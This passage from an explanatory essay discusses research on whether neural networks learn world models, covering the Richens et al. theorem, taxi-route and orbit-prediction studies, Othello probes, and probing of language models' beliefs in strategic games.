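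The maximum error in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth of the goals the agent can handle, and it rises as the agent's success rate drops. For goals of depth 101 and an event that happens half the time, the estimate is off by at most 0.075 if the agent succeeds 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, and by at most 0.1 if it succeeds half as often. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action has a given result once in a hundred times, the error for the first agent could be 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so its choices might not show whether that result ever happens. If an agent only pursues goals that it must meet at the very next step, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

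Real agents seldom meet a performance guarantee that covers every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. It also requires less general agents, since the goals need only combine two different sub-goals.

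### The lookup-table objection

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy, the rule that maps histories and goals to actions, contains a world model. They say they haven't shown that the agent uses this model to plan. An enormous table could implement the same policy by listing the right action for every combination of history and goal, and the extraction procedure would work on it equally well. Yet calling the table a model of the world seems as unhelpful as using that term for a program that plays noughts and crosses from a list of move sequences.

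The table would be too large for anyone to build. In a world with 20 states and five actions, there could be as many as 2 × 10²¹ different histories after ten steps, and each would need a separate entry for every goal. A competent network must therefore find its actions in some more compact way, but this need not be an explicit model. The network could use many local rules, like those that researchers found in the Othello network, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it uses such rules or an explicit model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg care about how a system works largely because this affects whether it will keep performing well in conditions it hasn't met.

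Richens and colleagues infer that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, since its policy depends on them. But each query runs the agent on one goal and yields one choice, and the probability of reaching door 2 can be recovered only by comparing the choices for many values of r. The activations in any single run need to contain only what determines that choice. The rest could be in the weights, like the links between the units of the robot that counts rounds. A probe for transition probabilities could therefore fail on an agent that satisfies the theorem.

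Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have learned a good model and still plan badly with it. Their procedure could then miss the model, whereas a probe might find it. So if a probe succeeds but the agent performs poorly, the agent may have a good model that it uses badly, or the probe may have made the agent's knowledge look better than it is.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a conflict of this kind. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin and a destination, then a compass direction for each street. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third from random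 walks. None of them received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

Between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes between new pairs of places were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the first network were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the last layer usually identified the intersection the taxi had reached.

Vafa and colleagues then applied two tests from the theory of finite automata. An automaton consists of states and rules for moving between them, and here a state is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination. If two routes lead to the same state, the same continuations should be possible after both, and the compression test checks whether the network treats such routes alike. If two routes lead to different states, the Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that some continuation is possible after one but not the other. The distinction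 test checks whether the network correctly identifies these continuations. Recall is the share of them that the network finds, and precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

Checking only the next move can be misleading because such continuations can be long. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because a column is rarely full.

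| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Some of the low scores may be due to how the tests are designed. The tests count a continuation as possible for the network only if the network gives each turn a probability above 1 per cent. A network that has seen only shortest routes may give a legal turn almost no probability because drivers never take it, which would lower its recall even if it had a perfect map. The compression test is also strict, since two routes fail if even one continuation passes the threshold after one route but not after the other.

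These complaints don't explain the city map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk network. The researchers added a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise be drawn, but the map still had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross their neighbours. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. So the network's mistakes weren't like occasional random errors made while following an accurate map.

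Detours did the most damage to the networks trained on shortest routes. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the first of these networks fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training sequences averaged about 41 tokens, so only about a third of routes would have included a detour. Nearly every detour therefore seems to have made the route invalid. When 10 per cent of turns were replaced, 8 per cent of routes were valid. For the random-walk network, 97 per cent of routes were still valid when half of the turns were replaced.

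The two original Othello networks performed differently on the same tests. The one trained on championship games failed both tests and could no longer play reliably after forced moves. The network trained on synthetic games did well on the tests and still played almost perfectly after forced moves. Researchers had also had the most success decoding and editing this second network's representation of the board, so the evidence from probes, interventions and behaviour is consistent in this case.

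### Orbits without gravity

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has discovered gravity. Kepler could predict planets' positions because he knew their orbits were ellipses. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to much else. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

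Their inductive bias probe trains the network further on a small amount of data for a new task and tests how it generalises, without reading activations. If what the network had learned was organised around Newton's quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), it should have quickly learned other tasks that depend on them, but it didn't. After learning from a few examples, it gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

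The researchers also trained the model to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r². Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. On a larger set of systems, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to describe the model's predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

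That comparison wasn't quite even, because the comparison model was given each planet's mass, while the network had to infer it from positions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so positions reveal little about it. This could explain some of the errors across many systems, but not the failure in our own solar system, where each planet's mass is constant and the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance.

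It is less surprising that a network trained on orbits would learn Kepler's description of their shape but not Newton's law of gravity. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit was a simple curve that the network could continue without calculating any force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts that the network did not learn gravity, says the reason remains unclear, and looks for it in the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of function it tends to learn. There was already evidence that these biases matter, because in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from a network trained on orbits after building Newton's laws of motion into its design.

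Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network on some of the labels. A network that had organised its knowledge around the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 on this consistency with or without earlier training on Othello games, and that training made it worse at telling different boards apart. When they trained a network to output the whole board, its boards often had wrong squares but still allowed the right set of legal moves. They conclude that such networks recover "enough of" the board to choose a move.

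This result is hard to compare with the probe results for Othello. These networks chose a legal move only about 90 per cent of the time, far less often than the original synthetic network. Random labels also penalise a sensible way of storing a board. A network that represents each square separately will represent two boards that differ by one disc similarly, and so tend to give them the same label. But networks that did better on the test also learned new facts about the board more easily, such as which player has more discs, so the test does measure something useful.

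### Beliefs and moves in strategic games

The taxi and orbit networks each learned from one kind of data, and their failures may not carry over to large language models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares what probes find in these models with what the models say and do. It uses three open-weight models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, since outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. The models played repeated two-player games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a larger version of a simple poker game, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

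Linear probes predicted hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the activations just before each model chose its move. These predictions, which the researchers call the model's internal beliefs, were more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers compared activations with the model's own word vectors instead of fitting an ordinary probe. A linear predictor that used only the information in the prompt did nearly as well as the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past moves. It was close to chance on facts that required more inference, so the models had done some of that inference themselves.

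The decoded beliefs gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds, and over long games they drifted from what probability theory requires. Even so, a player who acted optimally on them would have earned more than the model did in about 95 per cent of games.

This doesn't yet show that the models believed one thing and did another, because Sobotka and colleagues fitted the probes to the true answers. The probes therefore extract the best linear estimate available, whether or not the model uses it. Pushing the activations towards a particular belief had only a weak effect on the models' moves, as one would expect if much of the information were unused. But stating the decoded beliefs in the prompt didn't consistently improve the models' play either, and they tended to favour certain action letters whatever the payoffs. So at least part of the problem lies in turning a belief into a good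 move.

### Missing, partial or unused

These failures are of different kinds, and they don't all show the lack of a world model. Bad behaviour alone doesn't show that a model is bad, since a driver can misread an accurate map. In the strategic games there is direct evidence of poor use of information, because supplying the information didn't fix the play. The orbit network had a good method for predicting positions but lacked a particular explanation of them. By the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, it could still have a world model of where the planets are, though not necessarily a learned one, since a few past positions already reveal a great deal about where a planet is heading.

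The taxi networks are best described as having partial models. A network with nothing like a map could hardly have found new shortest routes 97 per cent of the time, and the probe's accuracy rose from 0.10 to more than 0.90 with training. But a network with a sound map would usually have found another legal route after one wrong turn. The network trained on shortest routes seems to have learned where streets lead when a taxi is on a sensible route to its destination, but little about what happens elsewhere. If so, its model is local, meaning that it is reliable only in the situations that training covered. The random-walk network, whose training routes crossed the city in every direction, coped with most detours but still produced impossible streets, so its knowledge was broader but not fully consistent.

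Probes could help test this reading. The published score is an average for one probe at each network's last layer, and it doesn't show how accurate the probe is just after a detour. If the probe stops finding the right intersection when the network starts to propose impossible turns, the network probably no longer represents the taxi's location. If the probe still finds the right intersection, the network may represent the location but not which streets leave from there, or it may represent both and fail to combine them. A second probe, for the streets that leave each intersection, could help distinguish these two cases.
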